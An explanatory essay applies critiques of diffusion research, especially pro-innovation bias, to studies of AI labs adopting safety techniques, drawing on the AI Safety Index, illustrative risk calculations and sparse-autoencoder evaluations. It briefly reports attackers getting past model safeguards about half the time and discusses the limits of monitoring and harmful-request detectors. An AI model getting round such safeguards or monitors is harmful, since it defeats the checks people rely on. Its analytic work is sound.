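# Pro-innovation bias and other critiques of diffusion research, applied to studies of AI safety adoption

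## What is diffusion research, and how is it applied to AI safety?

Diffusion research is the social science of how new ideas, practices and products spread through a group. It took its modern form in American rural sociology in the 1940s, and later spread to public health, marketing, education and development aid. In *Diffusion of Innovations*, the field's standard textbook, Everett Rogers (1983) counted 3,085 publications on the subject and spent most of a chapter on their flaws. In the 1970s, critics had begun to argue that diffusion researchers took the value of new things for granted and had too low an opinion of people who declined them. These arguments are now relevant to a much newer subject, the spread of AI safety methods among the companies that build AI.

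The field's appeal is partly practical, because useful things often spread slowly. Rogers gives the example of citrus juice, which prevents scurvy. In 1601 the English captain James Lancaster served lemon juice every day to the sailors on one of his four ships, and most of them stayed healthy. On the other three ships, 110 of 278 men had died by the halfway point of the voyage. The British Navy did not adopt citrus juice until 1795.

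### Basic concepts

An innovation is any idea, practice or object that its potential adopters see as new, even if it is neither recent nor an improvement. Diffusion is the spread of an innovation over time among the members of a group, such as farmers, hospitals or companies.

Adoption is a decision to use an innovation. Rogers reserved the word for a decision to make full use of it, but researchers often apply it to much less, and in studies of AI companies it can mean anything from a public announcement to routine use. Rejection is a decision not to adopt. Discontinuance is giving up an innovation after adopting it, perhaps out of disappointment or because something better has come along.

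Adopters may also change an innovation as they take it up, which diffusion researchers call re-invention. Researchers were slow to notice this. In 1954, Rogers asked an Iowa farmer about a weed spray, and the farmer described in detail his own peculiar ways of using it. Rogers then ticked "adopter" on the questionnaire because he had no other category for the farmer.

Rogers attributes much of the difference in how fast innovations spread to five qualities. People adopt an innovation more readily when it seems better than what it replaces, fits their existing values and needs, is easy to understand, can be tried on a small scale, and produces results that others can see. In each case, the potential adopter's perception matters more than an expert's.

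The cumulative number of adopters, plotted over time, usually forms an S-curve. The curve rises slowly at first because few members adopt in each period, steepens as more adopt, and levels off when few non-adopters remain, at a number of adopters called the ceiling. Rogers attributes the steep middle to conversation, because most people judge an innovation less by scientific studies than by what they hear from someone like themselves who has tried it. Adoption caused by others' earlier adoption is called contagion.

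Rogers also sorted adopters by date into innovators, early adopters, early majority, late majority and laggards. Stephenson (2003) explains in *The Somewhat Flawed Theoretical Foundation of the Extension Service*, a critique written for American farm advisers, that Rogers divided the bell-shaped curve of adoption dates at standard deviations on either side of the average. The categories are therefore relative, and on a bell curve about a sixth of the group will be classed as laggards because they adopted more than one standard deviation later than average, however fast the innovation spread and however good their reasons for waiting.

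### The hybrid corn study

The study that set the pattern for diffusion research was about hybrid corn, which breeders produce by crossing inbred lines and which reached Iowa farmers in 1928. According to Rogers, it yielded about 20 percent more per acre than the open-pollinated varieties it replaced, withstood drought better and suited mechanical pickers. But the seed lost its vigour after one generation, so farmers who had always saved seed from their best plants had to buy new seed every year.

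In 1941 Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross, rural sociologists at what is now Iowa State University, interviewed 259 farmers in two small Iowa communities. They asked each farmer to recall when and how he had adopted hybrid corn, and to describe himself and his farm. They published their results in 1943.

All but two of the farmers had adopted the seed by the time of the interviews. Cumulative adoption followed an S-shaped curve, rising to 10 percent by 1933, 40 percent by 1936, and eventually nearly 100 percent. The average farmer decided to adopt the seed about nine years after first hearing of it, and took three or four years to go from a first planting, usually a small trial plot, to planting nothing else. The earliest adopters had larger farms, higher incomes and more schooling than the later ones. Farmers typically first heard of the seed from a salesman, but neighbours more often persuaded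 them to use it.

Ryan and Gross concluded that success on a few farms changed the situation for the farmers who had held back. But they never asked farmers which other farmers they had got their information from, which Rogers considers a missed opportunity. They therefore had no record of who had influenced whom, and their idea of a social snowball was an intuition that fitted the evidence.

The measured spread of the seed also depended on whether one counted farmers or acres. In 1933, a tenth of the interviewed farmers had adopted hybrid seed. It covered only 0.7 percent of Iowa's corn acreage that year, according to figures reported in the economic historian Richard Sutch's *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests* (2008). The interviews covered only two communities, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but part of the gap probably comes from farmers who had planted only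 a few rows.

Rogers thought that the choice of crop had lasting consequences. He wrote that hybrid corn was undoubtedly profitable for every farmer in the study, and that most of the innovations researchers examined later were far less advantageous. Only two of the 259 farmers had not adopted the seed, so there was almost nobody to interview about rejection. There was also little need to ask whether adopters were all doing the same thing, since the seed's genetics left them little room to alter it. And if the seed was plainly good, late adoption seemed to reflect something about the farmer. A later bulletin by Ryan and Gross, *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, presented their work partly as a study of "technological conservatism".

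According to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*, the Iowa Agricultural Experiment Station funded Ryan and Gross's research to help get future farm innovations adopted. Other researchers then copied the study's design. According to a count Rogers cites, Ryan and Gross introduced fifteen of the eighteen most widely used new concepts and methods in rural sociologists' work on diffusion. The study's assumptions could easily have spread along with its methods.

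Even hybrid corn may have been a less clear case than it seemed in hindsight. Sutch re-examined field trials in which volunteer farmers across Iowa grew hybrid and open-pollinated varieties side by side. Between 1926 and 1940 the hybrids yielded at least 1 percent more in 164 of 166 comparisons by district and year. But hybrid seed cost two to three times as much, so a higher yield did not guarantee a higher profit. Sutch argues that hybrid corn had no clear economic advantage as late as the 1936 planting season. He attributes the early adoptions to a sustained publicity campaign by the US Department of Agriculture, whose secretary, Henry Wallace, had founded the leading hybrid seed company and still held a financial interest in it. On his account, later adopters responded to the droughts of 1934 and 1936, which showed how well one hybrid variety coped with dry weather. If Sutch is right,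 the first farmers adopted before the economic case was clear, and Ryan and Gross questioned them after the seed's success was widely known.

### The criticisms

Rogers accepted four criticisms of the field in 1983:

- Pro-innovation bias is the assumption that everyone should adopt an innovation, quickly, and without altering or rejecting it.
- Individual-blame bias is the habit of explaining non-adoption by the failings of the non-adopter and not by the system around him, such as rules, suppliers or an innovation that does not fit.
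- The recall problem is the error that enters when researchers know of an adoption and its date only from what adopters later tell them.
- The equality criticism is that diffusion can widen the gap between rich and poor, as in California, where by Stephenson's account 600 large growers controlled tomato production several years after the release of an expensive mechanical harvester, in place of 4,000 before.

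Critics later added two statistical objections. First, a researcher who fits an S-curve while an innovation is still spreading has to estimate the ceiling, and very different ceilings can fit the early figures about equally well. Second, adopters who copy their neighbours will produce an S-curve, but so will adopters who ignore one another and respond at different speeds to the same drought or fall in price. Sutch notes, following the economist Paul David, that the contagion model, in which adopters copy one another, is only one of many that fit the corn data.

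### How researchers measure adoption by AI companies

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A safety technique is a technical method meant to make a model or its use less dangerous. In watermarking, for example, the developer puts a detectable signal into the text or images a model produces so that others can trace where they came from. Safety measures include safety techniques and organisational practices, such as letting outsiders test a model before release or paying people who report flaws in it. A lab may also publish a safety framework, a policy on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them.

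Much of the public information on who has adopted which AI safety practices comes from scorecards. A prominent one is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from new technologies. The institute publishes the Index about twice a year, and the fourth edition (Summer 2026) appeared in July.

The assessment covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and the French company Mistral. The Future of Life Institute chose them based on their position in a public ranking of models in April 2026 and their continued investment, and required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek although the company had no model in the top ten at the time. The assessment uses 37 indicators in six domains.

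| Domain | Indicators | Examples of what they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities; outside testing before release |
| Current harms | 9 | Scores on safety benchmarks; watermarking; military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How a company identifies risks and who answers for them |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
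| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure; protection of whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Publishing the standing instructions given to a model; signing voluntary codes |

Staff at the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, news reports and a survey of the companies. Seven outside reviewers, specialists in machine learning or AI policy, then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew. They had descriptions of what each grade required but no fixed weights for the indicators, so each reviewer decided which mattered most. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains, and no company scored above a C+.

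The Index has the elements of a diffusion study, though it doesn't plot an S-curve. It covers a defined group of potential adopters and a list of things they might adopt, and its observations are repeated, with 35 of the 37 indicators carried over from the previous edition. According to the Index, five of the nine companies had published a safety framework. Four had weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger points, which is discontinuance or close to it. Other indicators, such as benchmark scores, which measure outcomes, and reviewers' opinions of a company's strategy, fit poorly because they have no adoption date.

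The Future of Life Institute openly says that the Index is meant to counter competitive pressures that may reward profits over safety. It does this by making the companies' practices visible and comparable, "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". That is a reasonable aim for an organisation of its kind, but it puts the institute in much the same position as the Iowa Experiment Station, which paid for research on how one innovation had spread because it wanted later innovations to spread.

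### How labs differ from farmers

The critics of diffusion research had farmers, doctors and villagers in mind, and not all of their points apply unchanged to AI labs. The most obvious difference is the number of potential adopters. Ryan and Gross studied 259 in two farming communities, while the Future of Life Institute covers nine labs worldwide, so the adoption rate moves by 11 percentage points when one lab changes its mind.

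It is also much harder to find out whether a safety technique works. By the late 1930s an Iowa farmer could consult a decade of yield trials or plant a few rows as a test. A lab cannot test a technique against a catastrophe that has never happened, and experts disagree about the leading techniques. One reviewer for the Index objected to relying mainly on interpretability, the attempt to understand a model from its internal workings, arguing that "detection is not prevention". The panel's comments were just as critical of monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

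Neighbours can see a farmer's corn, but much of what an AI lab does is secret. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose and that it cannot independently verify their claims. For example, it could not assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), because they rarely publish this. If there is no record of a lab using a safety measure, the lab may not use it or may simply not have disclosed it.

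The farmers also bought their seed from somebody else, whereas labs have often invented the techniques that outsiders credit them with adopting. Anthropic developed its own "constitutional classifiers", filters that screen what goes into and comes out of a model, and Google DeepMind built its own watermarking system. A lab that invents a technique hardly makes a separate decision to adopt it. A competitor that doesn't adopt the technique may doubt that it works, but it may also have its own equivalent or be reluctant to depend on a rival's design.

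## What is pro-innovation bias, and how does it enter a study?

The pro-innovation bias that Rogers described in 1983 combines four assumptions: everyone should adopt the innovation, they should adopt it quickly, they should not alter it, and they should not reject it. He and Floyd Shoemaker had pointed out the bias in *Communication of Innovations* in 1971, before most other criticism of the field appeared, but in 1983 he thought researchers had done very little about it. He found it especially troublesome because researchers almost never state it. It affects what they choose to study and what they count, where readers are unlikely to notice it.

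### The parts of the definition

Hybrid corn made it easy to believe that everyone should adopt an innovation, but Rogers wrote that many people, for their own good, should not adopt the innovations that researchers studied later. Researchers who assume that an innovation benefits everyone also tend to expect everyone to adopt it. Rosenkopf and Abrahamson (1999) write in *Modeling Reputational and Informational Influences in Threshold Models of Bandwagon Innovation Diffusion* that most researchers have therefore tried to explain how fast innovations spread, and few have examined how far they spread.

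The preference for speed is clearest in how researchers score adopters. In studies of how organisations adopt new computer systems, researchers usually rate an organisation as more innovative if it adopts more innovations, adopts them earlier and uses them more thoroughly, according to *Going Beyond the Dominant Paradigm for Information Technology Innovation Research* (Fichman, 2004). They then look for the traits that go with a high rating, such as size, technical expertise and supportive managers, which Fichman calls "the Right Stuff". They rarely ask what the organisation gained. Fichman attributes this partly to the difficulty of measuring results and partly to pro-innovation bias, the assumption that innovations are good and so more innovation must be better. The ratings also don't distinguish a firm that is waiting for evidence from one that has not been paying attention.

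Researchers assumed that nobody should alter an innovation, so they overlooked re-invention for about thirty-five years, by Rogers's estimate. They treated an innovation as something that passed unchanged from one adopter to the next. But adopters often know things about their own circumstances that the promoter doesn't, and they change the innovation to suit those circumstances. Rogers adds that people like to take an active part in adopting a new idea.

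Finally, a researcher who assumes that nobody should reject an innovation has little reason to study people who turn it down, give it up or have never heard of it. Rogers noticed that the field had also neglected campaigns to stop things from spreading, such as those against cigarettes and drugs. He argued that rejection may be sensible given what the person knows and needs, and that people always see their own decisions as right, at least when they make them. That is a useful assumption for an interviewer, but it doesn't show that a decision was good, because it applies equally to people who adopt something harmful.

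### Where the bias comes from

Rogers traced the bias first to funding. Organisations that promote innovations paid for much of the research, hired the researchers as consultants and might later employ their students. He did not accuse anyone of dishonesty. In his hypothetical example, a computer manufacturer asks a researcher to study how home computers are spreading and recommend ways to speed this up. The researcher can do the work impeccably and still never ask whether the buyers needed a computer, because the client has already settled that question. The drug company Pfizer sponsored Columbia University's well-known study of how doctors took up a new drug, and Rogers wondered how diffusion research might have developed if the doctors' own association had sponsored the study instead.

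A second cause of the bias would operate even without a sponsor. Successful innovations are easier to study than failed ones because they leave more adopters whom a researcher can find and question years later. A manufacturer may have records of its customers, but there is seldom a list of the people who considered the product and decided against it. Re-invention also makes adoption harder to measure, because a researcher who finds many versions of an innovation must decide which count as adoption. The standard method, a survey carried out after the spread is over, works best for an innovation that most people adopted in much the same form.

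The bias also enters when researchers choose their own topics. Rogers thought that, other things being equal, they would pick an innovation that was spreading quickly, because it looked more important and more relevant to policy. He considered this especially dangerous because it was largely unintentional. As a result of all this, he wrote, the field knew more about fast-spreading innovations than slow ones, more about adoption than rejection, and more about continued use than discontinuance.

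A general approval of novelty also lay behind these practical causes. Downs and Mohr (1976) wrote in *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Innovation* that "the act of innovating is still heavily laden with positive value." People wanted organisations to be innovative just as they wanted them to be efficient, even though progress and growth had by then lost much of their automatic appeal. Downs and Mohr were mainly trying to explain why studies of innovation contradicted one another so often, and their remark about values may bear on that puzzle. If innovativeness were a single admirable trait, the same kinds of organisation should show it whatever the innovation. The extreme variation in the findings suggests that a good deal depends on which innovation a researcher picks.

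### Bottle feeding

Rogers's main example of a harmful innovation that spread is bottle feeding among poor families in Latin America, Africa and Asia. In the 1960s and 1970s, multinational companies advertised infant formula heavily there, mainly on the radio and in newspapers. The printed advertisements showed plump babies with young, beautiful mothers and presented the bottle as something educated, well-off city families used. The companies also sent "milk nurses", employees in nurses' uniforms, to promote formula to new mothers in hospital delivery wards. By Rogers's account, the share of babies fed by bottle rose from 5 percent to more than 50 percent in many countries.

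Formula is safe if a family can afford enough of it and can prepare it with clean water and clean bottles. Most of these families could not. The powder often cost up to a third of a family's income, so parents watered it down. Many had only polluted water and no way to boil it, and they could not clean the bottles properly, so bacteria multiplied in them. The babies developed diarrhoea and malnutrition, and many died. Some recovered in hospital after a month or two of intravenous feeding, then went back to bottle-feeding at home and fell ill again.

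A diffusion researcher who copied the methods of the hybrid corn study would have recorded the spread of bottle-feeding as a great success. Adoption was rising steeply, and the researcher would have classed the mothers who still breast-fed as late adopters or laggards, although they were doing the better thing for their babies. To see this, the researcher would have needed data on infant health, which the standard questionnaire did not cover.

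The mothers also could not easily learn from experience. Rogers reports that many parents blamed infant diarrhoea on the evil eye, a harmful glance from someone who envied their healthy child. They protected their babies with amulets or kept them out of public view. If a mother believed this, neither she nor her neighbours had reason to suspect formula when her baby fell ill. People can warn others about an innovation only if they connect it with the harm.

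In the 1950s and 1960s, companies promoting bottle feeding based their advertising partly on findings from diffusion research. From the late 1970s, after church and student groups had begun to protest and the World Health Organization had opposed bottle feeding, some diffusion researchers studied how to persuade parents to return to breastfeeding. Rogers took this as a sign that the field was overcoming its bias. The cause was better, but the researchers were still helping a promoter to change other people's behaviour.

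The bottle-feeding case shows that a harmful innovation can spread widely, but not how often this happens. Rogers offered it as an extreme case, and he thought that most diffusion programmes benefited most of the people who adopted what they promoted. The case therefore does not support the opposite prejudice, that innovations are usually bad or that adopters usually improve them. Watering down the formula was a re-invention, and it was part of what made the product dangerous.

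### Four explanations of why things spread

Eric Abrahamson, a management scholar at Columbia University, asked why organisations adopt innovations that do them no good. In *Managerial Fads and Fashions*, Abrahamson (1991) argued that pro-innovation bias had made it hard even to ask when inefficient innovations spread and when organisations reject efficient ones. He sorted the possible explanations by whether the impetus comes from inside the group of potential adopters or from organisations outside it, and by whether the adopters are imitating anyone.

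| | Adopters do not imitate | Adopters imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Impetus from inside the group | Efficient choice | Fad |
| Impetus from outside the group | Forced selection | Fashion |

Efficient choice was the dominant explanation of why innovations spread. It assumes that organisations know what they want, know fairly well how efficiently each innovation would deliver it, and choose freely. If so, an innovation spreads because it serves its adopters. A weaker form of this conclusion holds if organisations start out unsure and learn from earlier adopters' results because, as Rosenkopf and Abrahamson point out, accurate information about profits will never lead anyone to adopt something unprofitable. Even then, the innovation serves the adopter by the adopter's own standards, and a company might efficiently adopt a practice that harms its customers.

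In forced selection, a powerful outsider decides what an organization adopts. O'Neill, Pouder and Buchholtz (1998), in *Patterns in the Diffusion of Strategies Across Organizations*, list many sources of this pressure, including regulators, courts, professions and public opinion, and note that firms quickly make changes that a powerful customer suggests. The practice then spreads because it suits the outsider, who may have misjudged its effects.

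A fad spreads when organisations copy others in their own group. Rosenkopf and Abrahamson model this by giving each organisation a threshold, the amount of pressure needed to overcome its reluctance. Suppose there are ten firms. The first adopts without encouragement, the second adopts once one other firm has, the third once two have, and so on. Each adoption triggers the next until all ten have adopted. If the second firm instead waits for two adopters, the process stops after the first adoption. The innovation is the same in both cases, and its quality plays no part in the result.

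A firm might give other firms' decisions so much weight because it fears looking backward to its investors if it holds out. It may also worry that the innovation will work and the firm will fall behind competitors that adopted it, or assume that so many adopters must know something it does not. These pressures are strongest when results are hard to judge, because decision-makers then rely on who else has adopted. In Rosenkopf and Abrahamson's computer simulations, bandwagons formed even when firms heard that earlier adopters had lost money. The simulations show only that such bandwagons are possible.

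Fashion also involves imitation, but outsiders such as consultants, business schools and the business press set the trend. According to Abrahamson (1996), a fashionable management technique has to look both rational (an efficient way to reach an important goal) and progressive (an improvement on older techniques). These outsiders therefore have a reason to keep replacing the techniques they supply. *Clashing Fashions and Institutions* (Abrahamson, Chang and colleagues, 2015) describes a sequence from management by objectives through job enrichment and quality circles to total quality management and beyond. Organisations that kept up could show investors and others that they were well run.

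Only efficient choice implies that whatever spreads is good for those who adopt it. Under the other three, what spreads may still be good, since a regulator may require something useful and a fashionable technique may work. But a rising adoption curve is weak evidence of value until one knows what is driving it. The Future of Life Institute, for example, tries to improve AI companies' safety practices through reputational pressure. This pressure may well change what companies do, but it could spread a useless practice as readily as a useful one, so its value depends largely on whether the institute has chosen the right indicators.

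In real cases, the reasons for adoption are often mixed. Rosenkopf and Abrahamson cite the business scholar Richard Rumelt's test of the idea that large companies split into separate divisions to manage a wide range of businesses. Between the 1940s and the 1960s, the companies that adopted this structure did tend to be the diversified ones. After that the link disappeared, which suggests that later adopters had some other reason. Studies of several other innovations have found the same two stages, in which organisations first adopted to solve a problem and later did so for different reasons, possibly to look good to others.

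O'Neill and colleagues describe how an innovation that worked for the first adopters can fail for later ones. Organisations in quite different circumstances hear of the early successes and copy the practice, overlooking the difference. Their examples are corporate mergers, which often fail even to break even, and downsizing, which by their account had not worked in a majority of cases. They also warn against judging a practice by its average result across all adopters, because if it helps one kind of firm and damages another, the average describes neither. Similarly, bottle feeding with formula was safe in a clean, well-off household but could kill in a poor one.

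### What sampling only the successes does to the results

Rogers worried that the choice of innovations distorts findings, but this was a judgement, and he had no figures to show how much. Denrell and Kovács (2015) supplied some in *The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions*, which examined practices that become popular and then fade. Researchers had usually studied these by picking a famous example, such as quality circles, in which small groups of employees meet to suggest improvements at work. The number of management articles mentioning quality circles peaked at 42 in 1982 and had fallen to 13 by 1986.

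Denrell and Kovács built a model that predicts how often writers will mention something in a given year:

expected mentions = exp[b1 + b2 ln(last year's mentions + 0.1) + b3 (direction of last change) + b4 ln(popularity of rivals) + b5 (age) + b6 ln(mentions two years ago + 0.1)]

The direction of the last change is +1 for a rise, 0 for no change and −1 for a fall, so the coefficient b3 measures momentum. A rise tends to bring on another rise if b3 is positive and a fall if it is negative. Denrell and Kovács fitted the model to the articles on quality circles and on total quality management. It described both fairly well, and the estimate of b3 was positive for both. The positive estimate for quality circles could easily have been due to chance, because there were only eight yearly observations.

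To test whether such estimates can be trusted, they first simulated 50,000 histories from the model, each 15 periods long, using coefficients they had chosen. An analysis of all the histories recovered the true values almost exactly. They then kept only the histories that looked like fads, meaning those that rose above 27 mentions in a year and later fell below 4. About 1 percent qualified. In this subset, the analysis overstated momentum by about a fifth and understated the effect of past popularity. In further simulations with no momentum, it could still find some. This happens because a history must climb high and then fall far to enter the sample, so it will contain long runs of rises followed by long runs of falls, whatever produced them.

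They then turned to real data, the text of the *New York Times* from 1985 to 2006, and counted the yearly mentions of all 662,868 words that first appeared in 1990 or later. Some, such as "iPod", "Taliban" and "Lewinsky", became very common, but about 63 percent received a single mention, and only 3.3 percent ever reached ten or more in a year. They picked out the 977 words, about one in 680, that had passed 54 mentions in a year and later dropped below 7.

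| Influence on popularity | Simulation, true value | Simulation, fad-like histories only | *New York Times*, all words | *New York Times*, fad-like words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's popularity | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Momentum | 0.10 | 0.12 | −0.24 | 0.11 |
| Popularity of rivals | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.21 | −0.06 |
| Age | −0.10 | −0.13 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Popularity two years ago | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

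In the newspaper data, the estimate for momentum changed sign when the sample was limited to fad-like words. Across all the words, a rise in one year went with about 21 percent fewer mentions in the next than the rest of the model would predict. Among the fad-like words, it went with about 12 percent more, although that estimate is only borderline statistically significant. Competition from other popular words also seemed much weaker in this group. Someone who studied only the fad-like words would have concluded that growth in popularity leads to more growth, when in the full data it tended to limit further growth.

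If momentum is real, a promoter should recruit new adopters as fast as possible. Denrell and Kovács suggest that growth may instead bring in many novices, who are the most likely to give up. In that case, the promoter would do better to support existing adopters.

The study measures newspaper mentions rather than adoptions, and its collection includes misspellings that were never going to catch on. The distortion was also much larger in the newspaper data than in the simulation. Denrell and Kovács accept that part of it may reflect a real difference, because people may respond to growth only once something is popular enough for them to notice. They also selected words that rose and then fell in popularity, whereas a typical diffusion study examines an innovation that became popular and stayed popular. The error in such a study can be in the opposite direction. Denrell and Kovács showed in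 2008 that a sample of popular practices makes the effect of past popularity look smaller than it is, so a researcher who studies only successes may underestimate contagion. There is no standard correction because the size and direction of the error depend on how the sample came about.

It can be hard to see what is missing from such a sample. Abrahamson and colleagues mention that businesses once experimented with company churches, company towns and employee vacations. Someone tracing the origins of modern employment would find the vacations but could easily miss the churches. The researchers therefore recommend studying many innovations of the same type together, and their own study covers 579 management techniques. A history of AI safety that began with the techniques labs now advertise would likewise leave out whatever the labs tried and quietly dropped.

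### In defence of the assumption

Some scholars have defended pro-innovation bias, or at least the values behind it. Rogers quotes the diffusion researcher J. D. Eveland, who saw "nothing inherently wrong" with favouring innovation. Eveland wrote in 1979 that many innovations are good ideas by almost any standard, and that encouraging their spread is close to a public duty. This seems right, since it would be odd to demand neutrality about a treatment for scurvy.

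Fichman argues more broadly that the bias has "a basis in reality". The economist Robert Solow famously estimated that technical progress has contributed more to productivity growth than any other single factor, and many studies have found that investment in information technology raises productivity. Organisations often choose strategies for sensible reasons, and those that persistently ignore useful innovations are more likely to fail. Lastly, the standard models explain much of the variation in adoption. One study of ten medical innovations in thirty hospitals accounted for 74 percent of the variation in how far the hospitals adopted them, and one of Fichman's own models accounted for 49 percent of the variation in firms' readiness to adopt new software development methods.

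The productivity argument is persuasive about innovation as a whole, but a study usually concerns one innovation. A few very valuable inventions could raise productivity even if most of the others were a waste of money. The survival argument holds only if organisations that make bad decisions lose out to competitors fairly quickly, and it has little bearing on harms to anyone other than the adopter. As for the hospital study, accurately predicting who will adopt an innovation is not evidence that they were right to adopt it. A good model of fashion might predict the spread of a useless technique just as well. Fichman does not really dispute this. He wanted researchers to continue with the standard approach, but also to ask whether an organisation had adopted the right innovation, at the right time and in the right way.

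The assumption is harmless when strong evidence other than the adoption figures shows that the innovation benefits nearly everyone who might use it. For example, a historian can ask why the British Navy took almost two centuries to adopt citrus juice without first having to show that the juice was beneficial. The assumption also does less damage when users can see the results soon and give up what does not work, because continued use under those conditions is some evidence that the innovation works. Some farm practices meet this standard, but bottle feeding did not, and many AI safety techniques also lack independent evidence of benefit.

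A researcher with no opinion about whether an innovation is good can still inherit pro-innovation bias from the sample, even when only describing how the innovation spread, for example who heard about it from whom. Denrell and Kovács asked purely descriptive questions about what drives popularity, and the choice of cases was enough to reverse one of their answers.

Eveland qualified his defence by saying that even when an innovation is overwhelmingly advantageous, its intended adopters will judge it by many different values, and a researcher who wants to understand their decisions has to see it from their points of view. A researcher who regards every refusal as a mistake is unlikely to ask the people who refused what they had noticed.

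## What if nobody knows whether the safety technique works?

The number of labs using a safety technique indicates safety only if the technique reduces risk. Field trials eventually established whether hybrid corn worked, but it is still unknown whether many AI safety techniques do. A researcher who treats every new adopter as progress is assuming that the technique works.

A safety technique may not work at all, or it may work on current models and stop working on later ones. It may also encourage a lab to release models it would otherwise have held back, so that the extra risk cancels some or all of the protection. The number of adopters can be the same in all three cases.

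### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, purely for illustration, that one could score a lab's risk of causing a disaster on a 100-point scale. A new technique lowers the score by 10 points if it works. If it doesn't work, it raises the score by 5 points, because the lab wrongly believes it is protected and takes more chances. Either way it costs 1 point, because the staff who run it would otherwise have done other useful safety work. If q is the chance that the technique works, the expected net gain for each lab that adopts it is:

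10q − 5(1 − q) − 1 = 15q − 6

The gain is zero when q is 0.4. Each new adopter lowers the expected risk when q is higher than that and raises it when q is lower.

| Chance that the technique works (illustrative) | Net gain per lab | Net gain per lab without false reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −3 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 7 |

If q were 0.2 and all nine labs in the AI Safety Index adopted the technique, each would be 3 points worse off on average, but a conventional diffusion study would count the universal adoption as a complete success.

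The result depends heavily on false reassurance. Without it, the gain would be 10q − 1, and the technique would be worth adopting if its chance of working were above 0.1. If false reassurance added 10 points of risk instead of 5, that chance would have to exceed 0.55. So to judge whether the spread of a technique is good news, we need to know how it affects a lab's release decisions as well as whether it works.

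For most safety techniques, q is a matter of judgement. Two well-informed experts might estimate it at 0.3 and 0.6, and they would then draw opposite conclusions from the same adoption figures.

The example also shows the value of evidence. When q is 0.4, a lab that adopts the technique untested gains nothing on average. If a lab could first find out whether the technique works, and adopt it only if it does, it would have a 0.4 chance of gaining 9 points, which is an average gain of 3.6 minus the cost of the test. A lab that delays adoption to run a good test may therefore do more for safety than one that adopts immediately, although it will appear later on the adoption curve.

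### When every lab uses the same technique

Pro-innovation bias includes a preference for adopters who leave an innovation unaltered. But if all the labs used one technique in the same form, they would also share its faults. Suppose again, for illustration, that q is 0.4, and that the technique either works at every lab or fails at every lab. The probability that it fails at all nine labs is then 0.6. If each lab instead used a different technique, and each technique had the same chance of working independently of the others, the probability that all nine would fail is 0.6⁹, or about 0.01.

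In either situation, an average of 5.4 labs have a failing technique. But with nine different techniques, at least one almost certainly works, and the other labs could copy it if they could tell which one it was.

If a failure at any single lab could cause a catastrophe, variety among labs makes a catastrophe more likely. The chance that at least one lab fails is 0.6 if all nine share a technique and more than 0.999 if they use nine independent ones. It would be better for each lab to use several techniques at once. Three independent techniques, each with a 0.4 chance of working, would all fail with probability 0.6³, or about 0.22.

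Developers already try to combine safeguards during training, in the finished product and after release, so that one may catch what another misses. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes this strategy, called defence-in-depth. Individual safeguards are far from reliable. In tests the update cites, skilled attackers given ten attempts got past a model's protections about half the time.

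Real safeguards are unlikely to fail independently, because labs build similar models by similar methods. A change in those methods could weaken several safeguards at once. The chance of a common failure is probably between the two extremes in the example. Re-invention may reduce that chance if the labs' versions differ in ways that affect whether they work.

### Sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which people cannot read directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild each list by combining a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to a recognisable concept, such as deception, so that they can inspect what a model represents internally without relying on what it writes.

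Researchers have no answer key to check the features against, so in 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested the tool on a practical task, detecting when a user was asking a model for help with something harmful. They compared it with linear probes, simple classifiers that learn from labelled examples and work directly on the activations.

Smith and colleagues trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others of a different kind. Some of the new prompts disguised a harmful request in ways that were absent from the training prompts. Others looked harmful but were innocent, such as an instruction to find synonyms for the main words in an alarming text. The researchers expected the sparse autoencoder to do well on these prompts, because a detector based on a few meaningful concepts should be less easily misled by superficial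 patterns.

The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used a single feature could not fit even the training data. Detectors with about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes also did worse on the autoencoder's rebuilt version of the activations, which suggests that rebuilding them lost some relevant information.

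The tool helped in one respect, by letting the team notice accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, which they then removed. This correction slightly favoured the linear probes in the comparison, since they might otherwise have learned the formatting instead of the harmful intent.

The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, while keeping the tool for debugging and exploration. They based this on more than one experiment. Other groups had reported disappointing results on other tasks, and most of the successes involved rather artificial problems. Smith and colleagues thought that if the tool were a major advance, it should be easier to find uses where it beat simpler methods. They suspected that the field had invested too much in it.

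Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at first looked promising for tasks such as finding faults in datasets, but simple methods could achieve similar results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, an informal account of research on the same question, describes how promising results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers had built a strong alternative for comparison. This discouraged them because they "really wanted SAEs to win". Pro-innovation bias can enter a laboratory test in this way because people who hope that a new method will succeed have less reason to improve the old one.

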